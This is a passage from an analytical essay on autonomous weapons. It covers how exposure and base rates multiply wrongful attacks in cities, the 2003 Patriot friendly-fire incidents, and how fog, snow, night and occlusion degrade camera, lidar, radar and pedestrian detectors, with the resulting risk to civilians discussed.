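| City, clear | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
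| City, fog | 7 | 499.5 | 1.4% |

The fog makes wrong attacks five times as common everywhere, but because the error rate is multiplied by the exposure, that means 0.4 more of them at sea and 400 more in the city. A commander who has a good map of where civilians are but ignores the weather could therefore misjudge the number of wrong attacks by hundreds in the city and by less than one at sea.

Blanchard and colleagues would place such results in a matrix of severity against likelihood, which they offer as a starting point. If killing civilians counts as "major" harm, the sea in clear weather rates as low risk, because the chance of at least one wrong attack is just under 10 per cent. In fog, that chance rises to about 40 per cent and the risk rates as high. The city rates as extreme in either weather, so its rating doesn't reflect the extra 400 attacks. Blanchard and colleagues also suggest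 raising the rating when the evidence behind a probability is weak, which seems right for a drone whose 1 per cent figure comes from a handful of trials.

Exposure affects how often errors happen as well as how much harm they do, because each additional object gives the software another opportunity to be wrong. In the example, the drone and its safeguards are the same in both places, but the chance of at least one wrong attack rises from 10 per cent at sea to near certainty in the city. This conflicts with their scheme, in which likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response, while all four parts affect severity.

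A low share of correct attacks does not settle whether the use is lawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) considers an anti-tank weapon that may attack civilian construction vehicles. It argues that any breach of the law would lie in a particular use, and that even a use that risked some of these mistakes could be lawful if destroying the tanks were critical and no more discriminate weapon were available. The ICRC is stricter and would call an attack with such foreseeable mistakes indiscriminate. Neither gives a numerical limit, but the city example looks hard to defend under either view, because few military advantages could justify about ten attacks on the wrong object for each tank.

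### The error rate a city would require

To make only 0.1 wrong attacks in the city, as it does at sea, the drone would need a false-positive rate of 0.1 ÷ 9,990, or about 1 in 100,000. That is a thousand times lower than its current rate, and testers would need a very large number of trials to confirm that the drone had achieved it.

The user could try to lower the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 by raising the drone's threshold. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, calculated how a search munition should vary its threshold during a sweep to have the best chance of attacking the real target among false ones. But if the drone's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that strict would let it detect only about 38 per cent of the tanks in clear weather and about 2 per cent in fog, so it would be safe mostly because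 it rarely attacked anything.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because they depend on the extreme tail of the bell curve, where real scores are least likely to follow it. A city may contain a few hundred objects that look almost exactly like tanks from above, and no plausible threshold would exclude them without also excluding the tanks.

### Patriot missiles over Iraq

Something close to this happened in 2003 with the Patriot, a largely automatic American air-defence system. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also fired at two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

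Two of those eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were wrong, although two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a rate of only about 1 in 20,000. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and the Patriots had hit them all while making the same two mistakes, the share of wrong engagements would have been 0.2 per cent. Kelsey Atherton's *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, published by Brookings, explains that the army had prepared the batteries for heavy missile attacks, but they instead faced large numbers of friendly aircraft.

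The rate also depends on what one counts. The Defense Science Board points out that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would put the error rate per observation far below 1 in 20,000. A manufacturer could quote either figure honestly. A user mainly needs to know how many wrong attacks to expect over the whole operation.

The Patriot was not fully autonomous, and its errors had several causes. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the battery that shot down a British Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment. In the other case, the operator approved the system's recommendation without checking it independently. So we can't use the episode to measure the error rate of an autonomous weapon, but it shows that a low base rate can produce deadly mistakes even in air defence, which CNA considered one of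 the easier settings.

According to Atherton, the army later required a person to decide on every attack against aircraft, but attacks on ballistic and anti-radiation missiles usually remained automatic. This change might not have saved either crew, because the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A rule that depends on the system's classification gives little protection when that classification is wrong.

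### Where the calculation is too simple

A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, so one munition can't make 100 mistakes. In the city, its single attack would have about a 9 per cent chance of hitting a tank. To produce all the attacks in the table, an army would have to launch about 109 munitions, and it would probably stop long before that if it noticed what they were hitting. Jacques found that false attacks also destroy the military value of these weapons, because a munition that blows up a van can no longer search for the launcher. This gives armies a military reason to avoid cluttered places, although it weakens as munitions get cheaper. The table better describes a reusable drone with a large supply of ammunition, which is also closer to what worries Scharre, a weapon that repeats its mistake until someone intervenes.

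The example also doesn't specify whether errors are independent. Suppose the army requires two drones to agree before either attacks. If their errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the city's wrong attacks fall from 100 to one, though the drones miss about half a tank more on average. But if the 1 per cent consists of 100 forklifts that this software always classifies as tanks, the second drone will agree with the first every time, and all 100 attacks will go ahead.

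Jacques works through a case between these extremes. Three kinds of non-target make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the total, and their chances of being falsely attacked are 5, 10 and 20 per cent, so the average chance is 10 per cent. Once one munition has wrongly reported an object as a target, that object is more likely to be of the most confusing kind, and the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5 per cent. Jacques advises planners to send munitions in from different directions, which should make their errors less alike. The benefit to the user of a second munition's report also depends on the place. In Jacques's simulations, using a second report more than doubled the chance of destroying the target where false attacks were common, but slightly reduced it in one case where they were rare and the warhead was highly lethal.

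Users can also narrow the search area. If intelligence places all 10 tanks in a depot with 90 other objects, the drone should make 0.9 wrong attacks instead of 100, and 91 per cent of its attacks will be correct. This is by far the easiest improvement available, and it needs no change to the software. It works because the person who chose the depot has already ruled out most of the objects the drone could mistake for tanks. It fails if the tanks leave, if the intelligence is out of date or if the drone strays outside the depot.

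The harm from each error also varies. Suppose that each wrong attack in the city kills two people in a vehicle, while each wrong attack at sea sinks a ferry and kills all 500 people on board. The expected deaths are then about 200 in the city and 50 at sea, a ratio of 4 to 1, compared with 1,000 to 1 for wrong attacks. But about nine missions in ten at sea would harm no civilians, so a navy could build up a reassuring safety record before the weapon sank its first ferry.

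Finally, the formulas and the table cover mistaken identity but not bystanders killed in correct attacks. If each correct attack on a tank in the city kills two civilians nearby, the drone's 9.5 successes kill 19, and reducing the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000 would not prevent any of these deaths. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) reports an analysis of over 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. Most resulted from human error: attackers either mistook civilians for combatants or missed signs that civilians were present.

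Casualty records suggest how much exposure, along with deliberate attacks on civilians, may matter. Action on Armed Violence (2026), which counts casualties in English-language news reports, found that civilians made up 96 per cent of the people killed or injured by explosive weapons in populated areas in 2025, and 31 per cent elsewhere. Its earlier ten-year count, which Airwars' *90 percent of victims of explosive weapons in cities are civilians* (2021) summarised, gave 91 and 25 per cent. These figures cover all explosive weapons, whether a person or a machine chose the target, and don't separate errors from intended attacks. They show the effect of exposure in real wars, but not how an autonomous weapon would compare.

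A weapon with more false positives can kill fewer civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and a few dozen office workers next door. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the headquarters. A small armed drone would shoot the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The essay concludes that the attacker must choose the drone because it is expected to kill fewer civilians.

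That conclusion depends on the drone staying inside. It shoots roughly half the civilians it meets, and this high error rate is tolerable in the example only because it meets so few. If it flew into the office next door and met 40 people with telephones, the same rate would mean about 20 more deaths, and the bomb would have been the safer choice. The essay assumes tight geographical limits, which affect its result more than the quality of the drone's software does.

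### The glacier as an illustration

The glacier is a deliberately extreme case, with no civilians exposed. *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021) reports that the engineers behind a civilian polar rover called Yeti gave it no obstacle detection because ice sheets are so open. The same rover would be dangerous on a city street. Even in open terrain, however, visibility can be poor, and *Robotics in Snow and Ice* (2022) noted that blizzards drastically degrade a robot's perception.

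Even where there are no civilians, Blanchard and colleagues count troops and the natural environment as exposed, so a mistaken attack on the glacier could still hit the user's own soldiers. *Fragile Barriers* (Chong, 2017) adds that polar environments are unusually sensitive to damage, and that the law of war tends to judge the severity of such damage by its effects on people. A calculation that counts only civilians also leaves out environmental damage that doesn't affect people.

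Antarctica has the emptiest ice, but a military could not lawfully test the weapon there. The Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", including manoeuvres and weapons tests, though military personnel and equipment may support peaceful work such as science. Chong doubts that the ban would hold in a war, since a state acting in self-defence might set the treaty aside. A treaty also barred warlike use of the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, but Germany, which had signed it, used the islands for military purposes in the Second World War. The rest of the Arctic has no general ban on military activity, and Chong thinks the Arctic states are unlikely to accept one because they need to defend their own territory. A battle on ice would more likely take place there, where some people live.

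## What fog, rain and snow do to machine perception

The figures for fog in the worked comparison were invented. Self-driving car researchers have measured the effects of weather, and their results vary widely. In one recent study fog barely affected five object detectors, while in an older one a single snowfall made nearly every method of spotting obstacles on a road fail. The effect depends largely on the sensor, the distance and the weather in the training data.

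### How fog hides an object

Fog droplets scatter light in all directions. Part of the light from an object therefore never reaches the camera, and daylight that the droplets scatter into the lens takes its place. The Koschmieder model, a formula from the 1920s, describes both effects:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. Over a distance d, t = exp(−βd), where β measures how thick the fog is. The loss is exponential because each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it.

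Visibility is conventionally the distance at which 2 per cent of an object's contrast survives. Contrast falls with distance d as exp(−βd), where β is the extinction coefficient of the air. Since exp(−3.9) is about 0.02, visibility is about 3.9/β. If visibility is 200 metres, 38 per cent of an object's contrast survives at 50 metres and 14 per cent at 100 metres.

Many cameras record brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a tank and the wall behind it differ by 50 steps in clear air. In this fog they differ by 19 steps at 50 metres, 7 at 100 metres and only 1 at 200 metres, which is about the size of the camera's random noise. Software can increase the contrast, but this also amplifies the noise.

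The contrast a target loses depends on its distance as a share of the visibility. A tank 500 metres away in a light mist with 2 kilometres of visibility loses as much contrast as a tank 50 metres away in fog with 200 metres of visibility. A mist that a driver would hardly notice might therefore affect a weapon that searches from half a kilometre away.

A drone above the fog also looks through more of it at a slant than straight down. If the layer is 50 metres thick, 38 per cent of the contrast survives when the drone looks straight down. At 30 degrees below the horizontal, the light crosses 100 metres of fog and 14 per cent survives. At 10 degrees, less than half a per cent survives. The drone might therefore recognise a tank directly below it but fail to detect the people walking towards the tank from a few hundred metres away.

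Researchers use the same formula to add artificial fog to clear photographs. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that one collection of these images, Foggy Cityscapes, contains only even, daytime fog. Real fog drifts in banks, and at night headlights and fires light it from within, so good results on artificial fog are weaker evidence of performance in real fog than they seem.

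### Rain, snow and drops on the lens

Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets and much farther apart, so a camera can usually see farther through rain than through fog. But rain leaves streaks in the image, and wet roads reflect lights and vehicles, making them appear twice.

Falling snow puts bright, moving specks between the camera and the scene, while snow on the ground covers the textures and outlines that the software learned to recognise. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) reports that snowflakes can trigger false positives and that a drop of water on the lens can obscure part of the image. The drop hides the same part of every frame however near the object is, so the fog formula does not cover this effect. A wiper would help, but few small drones have one.

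### Lidar, thermal cameras and radar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The light crosses the fog twice, so the share that returns is t² instead of t. If the fog scatters the laser about as strongly as it scatters daylight, that share in the 200-metre fog is 14 per cent at 50 metres, 2 per cent at 100 metres and 0.04 per cent at 200 metres. Nearby droplets also reflect some of each pulse and can register as objects. Lidar partly compensates by using timing to distinguish a reflection from 5 metres away from one 80 metres away, which a camera can't do.

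Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, at wavelengths around 20 times longer than those of visible light. These longer wavelengths pass more easily through haze and thin fog with very small droplets, but thick fog blocks them too. Rain and snow tend to even out surface temperatures, so a parked vehicle stands out less from the ground.

Radar waves are longer still, about 4 millimetres for a typical car radar, and they lose little strength passing through fog droplets. Raindrops and wet snowflakes are closer in size to the wavelength. *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (Zhang, Abdulatif and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which rain and snow affected radar signals significantly, while dust storms and smoke had minimal effect.

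| Sensor | In fog | In rain and snow | In any weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Contrast fades quickly with distance | Streaks, flakes and drops on the lens | Detailed image, but needs light |
| Thermal camera | Better than a camera in thin fog, little better in thick fog | Temperature differences shrink | Works in the dark; warm objects look alike |
| Lidar | Loses light twice; droplets reflect pulses | Drops and flakes reflect pulses | Accurate distances, few points on far objects |
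| Radar | Little loss | Weaker signal, extra reflections, ice on the sensor | Good on distance and speed, poor on shape |

Radar works best of the sensors in fog, but it is the worst at telling similar objects apart. It may detect a large metal object moving at 30 kilometres an hour through thick fog, yet the user still needs to know whether the object is an armoured vehicle or a bus.

### Spotting obstacles in daylight and in snow

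Lis and colleagues wanted to detect objects missing from the training data, such as cargo that has fallen off a lorry. Their software finds the road in a photograph, erases a square patch of it 200 pixels across, and redraws the patch to match its surroundings. It repeats this with overlapping patches, so that at least one is likely to cover the whole of any obstacle, and averages the results. This removes objects such as crates but leaves plain road looking much the same.

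A second network compares the original picture with the redrawn one and scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to an obstacle. Simply subtracting one picture from the other would count every road marking as a difference, because the redrawn road never matches the original perfectly. Lis and colleagues trained this network on ordinary street scenes with people, vehicles and road signs pasted onto the road as stand-ins for obstacles.

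They then tested it on 160 photographs that they had taken themselves, 105 in daylight and 55 during a snowfall. They used two measures that are standard in this field:

- Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of flagged pixels that really belong to an obstacle, with recall, the share of obstacle pixels that the software flags. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and random guessing scores about the share of pixels that are obstacles.
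- FPR95 is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall. The tester lowers the threshold until the software flags 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels, and then counts what share of the ordinary road it has flagged as well. Lower is better.

| Method | AP, daylight | AP, snowfall | FPR95, daylight | FPR95, snowfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing and redrawing the road | 84.7 | 55.3 | 2.3 | 10.8 |
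| Separate outlier detector | 70.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 54.0 |
| Redrawing the whole scene from its labels | 34.5 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Uncertainty of the labels (softmax entropy) | 26.2 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 60.9 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 13.0 | 0.8 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| Dirichlet uncertainty | 11.7 | 0.6 | 31.6 | 45.5 |
| Training on unlabelled leftovers | 8.7 | 2.9 | 48.6 | 22.6 |
| Learned density of normal features (better version) | 2.3 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 38.6 |

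In snow, only two methods had an average precision above 3 per cent. Several of the others had hardly worked in daylight either, but the outlier detector fell from 70.8 per cent, the second-best daylight score, to 3 per cent or less. It also had the lowest false-positive rate in daylight, so anyone choosing a system on daylight results could easily have picked it.

Even with the winner's FPR95 of 10.8 per cent in snow, most of the pixels flagged are false alarms, because obstacles typically cover less than 2 per cent of the road. If they cover exactly 2 per cent, about 46 per cent of the pixels flagged at this setting are real obstacles in daylight, but only 15 per cent are in snow. The same base-rate effect produced so many wrong attacks in the city example.

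Lis and colleagues added random noise to the training pictures and slightly blurred all the pictures to stop the network from reacting to rough asphalt. Removing the noise lowered average precision in daylight from 84.7 to 77.7 per cent, but in snow it raised average precision from 55.3 to 65.7 per cent and cut FPR95 from 10.8 to 3.8 per cent. Blurring also helped in daylight and hurt in snow. (The paper gives two daylight scores for the version without blurring, 80.5 and 71.4 per cent, both below 84.7.) An engineer who tuned the system for rough roads would therefore have made it worse in snow without knowing it. Lis and colleagues concluded that no single solution to distribution shift exists.

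All 55 snow pictures come from one sequence, so the test can't separate the effect of the snow from the effect of the particular road and objects. The methods are also old now.

### Better scores since, but little real snow

Scores for detecting road obstacles in mostly good conditions have improved greatly since 2021. That year, the best method in the benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* reached an average precision of 85.1 per cent and an FPR95 of 0.8 per cent on its obstacle pictures. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) lists a method that reached 98.4 and 0.04 per cent on the same set. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* also provides 85 pictures taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but it excludes them from its experiments because they differ too much from the training data. The higher scores are therefore little evidence of how well these methods work in snow.

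Using video has brought further gains, because an object such as a crate stays on the road from one frame to the next and software can combine information from several frames. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 existing methods with two new ones on up to four sets of road videos. The better new method, built on Meta's general-purpose model SAM 2, had an FPR95 of 6.2 per cent on a German set, compared with 22.8 per cent for the best single-image method. Its FPR95 was 3.9 per cent on a Chinese set and 25.6 per cent on an Indian one. All methods produced many false positives on the Indian roads, probably because they had learned from German ones, and example pictures suggest that night made this worse. The paper did not report scores by weather.

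The base rate matters even more on the Chinese set. Obstacles cover only about 0.02 per cent of the pixels there, so an FPR95 of 3.9 per cent means roughly 200 wrongly flagged pixels for each correctly flagged one. The method's average precision was 2.1 per cent, the highest of all the methods tested on that set.

Newer benchmarks do include bad weather, though each has a weakness. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, collected 468 photographs from the internet, 218 of them in conditions such as fog, blizzards, sandstorms and darkness. They found that leading methods deteriorated substantially. Liu and colleagues reached a milder conclusion with 1,200 computer-generated pictures. In their city scenes, for instance, bad weather raised the FPR95 of one of the best methods only from 6.0 to 6.8 per cent, and across all scenes and methods the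 rise averaged about one percentage point. (Their introduction gives a larger rise, from 7.8 to 11.0 per cent, which doesn't match their detailed results.)

The photographs are probably the better guide, because an image generator reproduces how snow usually looks but not necessarily how it affects a lens. In October 2026, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues published *DriveOSS*, a benchmark with no artificial weather. They drove past real boxes, ladders and shopping trolleys in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions with a lidar and six cameras, and found that unfamiliar objects remain a major challenge. However, the test set has only two snowy sequences.

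### Detectors that have trained only on clear days

Recognising a familiar kind of object is closer to what a target-recognition system does than noticing an unfamiliar one is. Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people in 12,424 pictures, all taken on clear days. In November 2026 they reported in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* how the detectors performed, without further training, on real pictures of fog, rain, snow and night. Their score is average precision over the four types of object, and it counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

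| Condition | Test pictures | Fall in average precision, all four types | Fall for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 35–49% |

Fog did surprisingly little harm. Mahin and colleagues did not report how thick it was, which probably matters a great deal. Under the Koschmieder model, a car 30 metres away in fog with 400 metres of visibility keeps about three quarters of its contrast. Fog can also hide distant objects from the people who label the pictures, and unlabelled objects are left out of the test. The result is good evidence that moderate fog at short range is manageable, but it is no evidence about dense fog or long range.

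Darkness was much worse than any weather. This is a problem for military use because armies often move at night, when darkness may make people nearby hard to detect. The best of the five detectors found 55 per cent of people on clear days, 42 per cent in rain and 36 per cent at night. It missed more people in these conditions, but its precision hardly changed. Another detector made the opposite error at night, when more than four in five of the objects it labelled as cars were something else. Two systems with similar falls in average precision can therefore endanger people in different ways.

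The results for buses fell by 51 to 68 per cent in rain, but the samples are small. The fog pictures contain only 23 buses and the night pictures only 22 trucks. The training and test pictures also come from different collections, filmed with different cameras in different countries, so some of the fall may reflect the place rather than the weather. None of the five detectors is a 2026 design.

Mahin and colleagues also measured the average gap between how confident each detector was and how often it was right. For the three fast, widely used YOLO detectors, the gap stayed below 3 percentage points in every condition. For the detector DETR, it grew from 44 points on clear days to 58 at night. A weapon with a YOLO detector could at least hold its fire when the detector's confidence was low. But the measure covers only objects that a detector reports. A person it fails to detect has no confidence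 score, so the user gets no warning.

### What it costs to find the missed objects

Taylor and colleagues measured the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. They used one ready-made detector without retraining it, and set a separate threshold for each kind of weather so that the detector would miss at most 20 per cent of objects on average. Their images were 889 photographs of fog, rain, snow and blowing sand, and a larger set of driving pictures taken by day and night.

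The method worked in bad weather with a moderate number of false alarms. The detector missed about 19 per cent of objects in each condition and raised between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per picture. With a single threshold for all four conditions, it missed 25 per cent in fog. At night, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects, and reducing that to 20 per cent produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per picture.

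The detector missed 11 to 18 per cent of the objects even at an extremely low threshold, so no setting could have guaranteed that it would miss at most one in ten.

For a weapon, these figures matter mainly for the second detector that would block an attack when people are nearby. If the night figures applied, that detector would report dozens of non-existent objects in each picture even when allowed to miss a fifth of the people, and the weapon would almost never fire.

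Taylor and colleagues prefer to let the user state directly how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. If a reported object has probability p of being real, keeping the report produces 1 − p false alarms on average. Dropping it produces p misses on average, which the user considers as bad as λp false alarms. The user should therefore keep the report when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). Someone who would accept 99 false alarms to avoid missing one bystander should act on any report with a probability of 1 per cent or more. Someone who thinks that one wrong attack is as bad as 99 missed tanks should require a probability of at least 99 per cent before attacking.

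The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and fog distorted them. Of the reports given a probability of about 9 per cent, 17 per cent were real. Such an underestimate errs on the side of caution when the report is of a target, but understates the danger when it is of a bystander. The separate thresholds also need information about the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone and could not reliably identify fog.

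### Radar in snow

Engineers often describe radar as the sensor that works in any weather. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with K-Radar, a set of South Korean radar recordings in seven kinds of weather. They trained one model on 8,764 frames from normal weather and another on the same number from a mixture of all seven kinds, then tested both in every condition. The table gives the average precision for ordinary cars with one of their two networks.

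| Weather | Trained on normal weather | Trained on all weather |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.9 | 32.3 |
| Rain | 23.4 | 40.6 |
| Fog | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Sleet | 21.0 | 53.9 |
| Light snow | 17.8 | 81.7 |
| Heavy snow | 0.0 | 17.8 |

The rows can't be compared because each kind of weather was recorded on different roads with different traffic, which is why both models score higher in fog than in normal weather. Within each row, the difference between the two scores shows how much worse a model does in weather it wasn't trained on. In heavy snow, the model trained only on normal weather scored zero for cars, buses and trucks.

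Snow also weakened the received signal considerably, possibly because ice or snow covered the sensor. Radar waves may pass through falling snow quite well but not through a layer of ice on the sensor's housing.

The results were different on a second set of recordings, over 180,000 frames that Bosch had collected in eight German cities with five radars on each car. Models trained in normal weather did at least as well in rain as models trained on rain. This set contained no snow, so it doesn't contradict the worst of the Korean results, but it suggests that the quality of the radar data matters as much as the weather. The study is two years old and newer radars may do better, but its results are enough to reject the claim that radar is immune to weather.

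### Which remedies work

Training on bad weather often reduces errors, but not always. On K-Radar, it raised average precision in light snow from 18 to 82 per cent. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports that a single network trained across fog, rain, snow and night outperformed networks specialised in one condition by up to 12 points at night, on a measure of overlap between predicted and true outlines. On the Bosch recordings, however, mixed training brought no advantage. When Liu and colleagues added their artificial weather to the training data, the FPR95 of one method fell from 7.2 to 6.0 per cent on a varied set of real photographs but rose slightly on the road-obstacle set.

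A more basic difficulty is the shortage of training images taken in bad weather. *SnowyLane* (2025) reports that large driving datasets contain only a few images of falling snow and none of snow-covered roads. In the *DriveOSS* training set, 212 of the 2,240 frames are snowy, and those 212 all come from one sequence. Civilian researchers can drive out in any snowstorm and still have few examples, so a military that needs images of enemy vehicles in snow is likely to have fewer.

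Adaptation is meant to get around this by using unlabelled pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptation based Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, gave a detector labelled pictures of clear weather and unlabelled pictures of fog or rain. They added a classifier trained to tell from the detector's internal features which weather a picture shows. Training reverses the classifier's learning signal before passing it to the detector, so the detector learns features that don't reveal the weather. The method does this for whole pictures and for individual objects, and it gives more weight to the pictures whose weather is easiest to recognise. Ideally, the detector ends up relying on what a car looks like in any weather.

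According to Taylor and colleagues, an earlier version of the method raised average precision on artificial fog from 23 to 42 per cent, close to the 46 per cent of a detector trained with labelled fog. On photographs of real fog, however, the adapted detector scored 20.4 per cent, slightly below the 21.4 per cent of the detector they compared it with. This was one test on a small set, but tests on real fog are the kind that matter for a weapon.

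Combining sensors is probably the most promising remedy, since radar keeps working in fog that obscures a camera's view. It helps less when the same weather affects all the sensors, as wet snow can by covering the camera lens, lidar window and radar housing. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a set of questions about driving scenes recorded with camera, lidar and radar, starts from the observation that bad weather makes sensors unreliable and their readings conflict. Someone then has to decide which sensor the system should rely on. Fog will mostly stop a weapon from attacking if all its sensors must agree, but a weapon that can attack on radar data alone does so without the camera, the one sensor that could have distinguished a bus from an armoured vehicle.

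That choice is easier for a detector that protects bystanders, because any sensor that registers a person could block the attack.

### From cars to weapons

Some of these findings apply directly to autonomous weapons, because the physics of fog is the same for a drone as for a car, and both use similar cameras and software. A target-recognition system trained in clear weather will probably also lose accuracy in weather it wasn't trained on, and its score on a clear day will probably be a poor guide to how much it loses.

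The losses measured in driving tests don't show how large the losses would be for weapons. Most objects in driving pictures are within a few dozen metres and appear from the side. A drone may look down from several hundred metres, where a person covers only a few pixels. Fog hides more at a distance, and small objects give the software less detail, so the figures for cars may understate the losses for drones. But a military can afford better sensors than the ordinary cameras used in most of these tests, and a tank in an open field may be easier to find than a pedestrian in traffic.

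Taylor and colleagues note that a false alarm may only make a car slow down unnecessarily, while a miss can cause a collision. A car maker therefore has good reason to accept many false alarms. For a weapon searching for targets, a false alarm can be a wrongful engagement, so using the car's detection threshold would make such engagements more likely.

A self-driving car can also slow down or stop when its confidence is low, and wait for a driver to take over. A loitering munition can refrain from attacking, which is the safe choice in nearly every case, but it can't wait indefinitely for the fog to lift. When its battery or fuel runs out, it must attack, crash or destroy itself. To make it safe in bad weather, a designer has to ensure that the confidence required for an attack never drops as the battery or fuel runs low.

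Hardly any measurements from real battlefields are public. Militaries have little reason to reveal in what weather their weapons fail, since an enemy would exploit it. The war in Ukraine shows that this concern is realistic. In November 2025, news agencies reported that Russian troops had used thick fog to enter the city of Pokrovsk while Ukrainian drone crews struggled to spot them. People flew most of those drones, so the episode gives no error rate for autonomous weapons, but it does show that fog can blind the sensors such weapons would rely on and that soldiers plan their movements to exploit this.

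In war, unlike in ordinary traffic, people may choose to travel because cameras work badly in bad weather. Troops may move in fog so that drones can't see them, and civilians who want to flee or fetch water have the same reason to go out. Both groups may then be on the same roads at the same time, when a weapon is less able to tell them apart.

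## Why cities cause more errors: clutter, obstruction and ambiguous objects

In a city, walls, vehicles and crowds hide people even in perfect weather, and many ordinary objects look like military ones. Even a weapon that could detect everyone would still have to determine who is a civilian, a problem that better sensors don't solve. Yet driverless taxis now cover millions of miles in dense cities and injure far fewer people than human drivers do, so cities aren't simply too complicated for machines.

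### Objects that resemble targets

A target profile might describe a tank as a warm metal object about seven metres long. On a steppe, few other objects fit that description. In a city, lorries, buses, excavators and generators fit it at least partly, and a partial match may be enough for the weapon to classify an object as a tank when a wall hides the rest of it. An excavator's arm above a fence can look much like a gun barrel. A city therefore tends to increase both the number of objects, as in the worked comparison, and the false-positive rate for each one.

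*UAV-DETR* (2026) compares a new detector for small drones with older ones. In a city scene with trees and a mixed background, most of the older detectors marked birds as drones, while the new one made no mistakes. These pictures are examples the developers chose, so they don't show how often the error happens.

Clutter also differs from one city to another. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained a pedestrian detector on KITTI, a standard collection of German street images, and tested it on 350 images from Lagos that they labelled themselves. Its average precision fell from 88 to 45 per cent. A detector trained on CityPersons, another collection of street images, scored 74 per cent on the same Lagos images. The collections differ in camera, size and labelling as well as place, so the streets may not explain the whole fall. Still, a military that tests a weapon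 in one city may overestimate how well it will work in another.

More training images reduce errors in cities only if they show things like half-hidden tanks and excavators behind fences. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises training on more than 800,000 images. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that this is only four to nine hours of footage at video speed, and they doubt that it is enough. The total matters less for a city than how many of the images show such scenes.

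### People behind walls, cars and other people

A detector learns what whole people look like, so its confidence score drops when a van hides someone's legs. Onyenweaku and colleagues measured this effect on KITTI, whose labels record whether each pedestrian is fully visible, partly hidden or largely hidden. YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, missed 3 per cent of the fully visible pedestrians and 27 per cent of the largely hidden ones. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away, at an average of 17 metres against 13, so distance may explain a little of the gap.

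Older detectors had the same weakness. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, written in 2022, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) list the results of ten detectors from 2018 to 2022 on CityPersons. The detectors missed 9 to 11 per cent of people who were at least 65 per cent visible, and 33 to 53 per cent of people who were less visible.

Developers usually quote the first of these scores. Feifel and colleagues object that it can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car because something covers too much of them. Quoting this kind of score would be worse in weapons testing, because the people most likely to go unnoticed near a tank are those sheltering behind something, and the score would leave them out.

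*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors miss more people when any joint is hidden, and do worst when the lower body is hidden, as it is behind a parked car. Detectors also miss people more often when their legs are together, which often means they are standing still. Both conditions may well apply to someone taking cover in a street.

Crowds also cause errors when the software removes duplicate detections. Detectors typically propose several boxes for each person, then delete any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. A common limit is an overlap of half the two boxes' combined area. If two people appear equally large and one stands less than a third of a body's width to the side of the other, their boxes exceed this limit and the software deletes one of the boxes.

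Missing some people in a crowd is a minor fault in a detector that blocks attacks near people, because it only has to find one of them. The fault matters more if the weapon or its user relies on the count to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, because the count will be too low where the crowd is densest.

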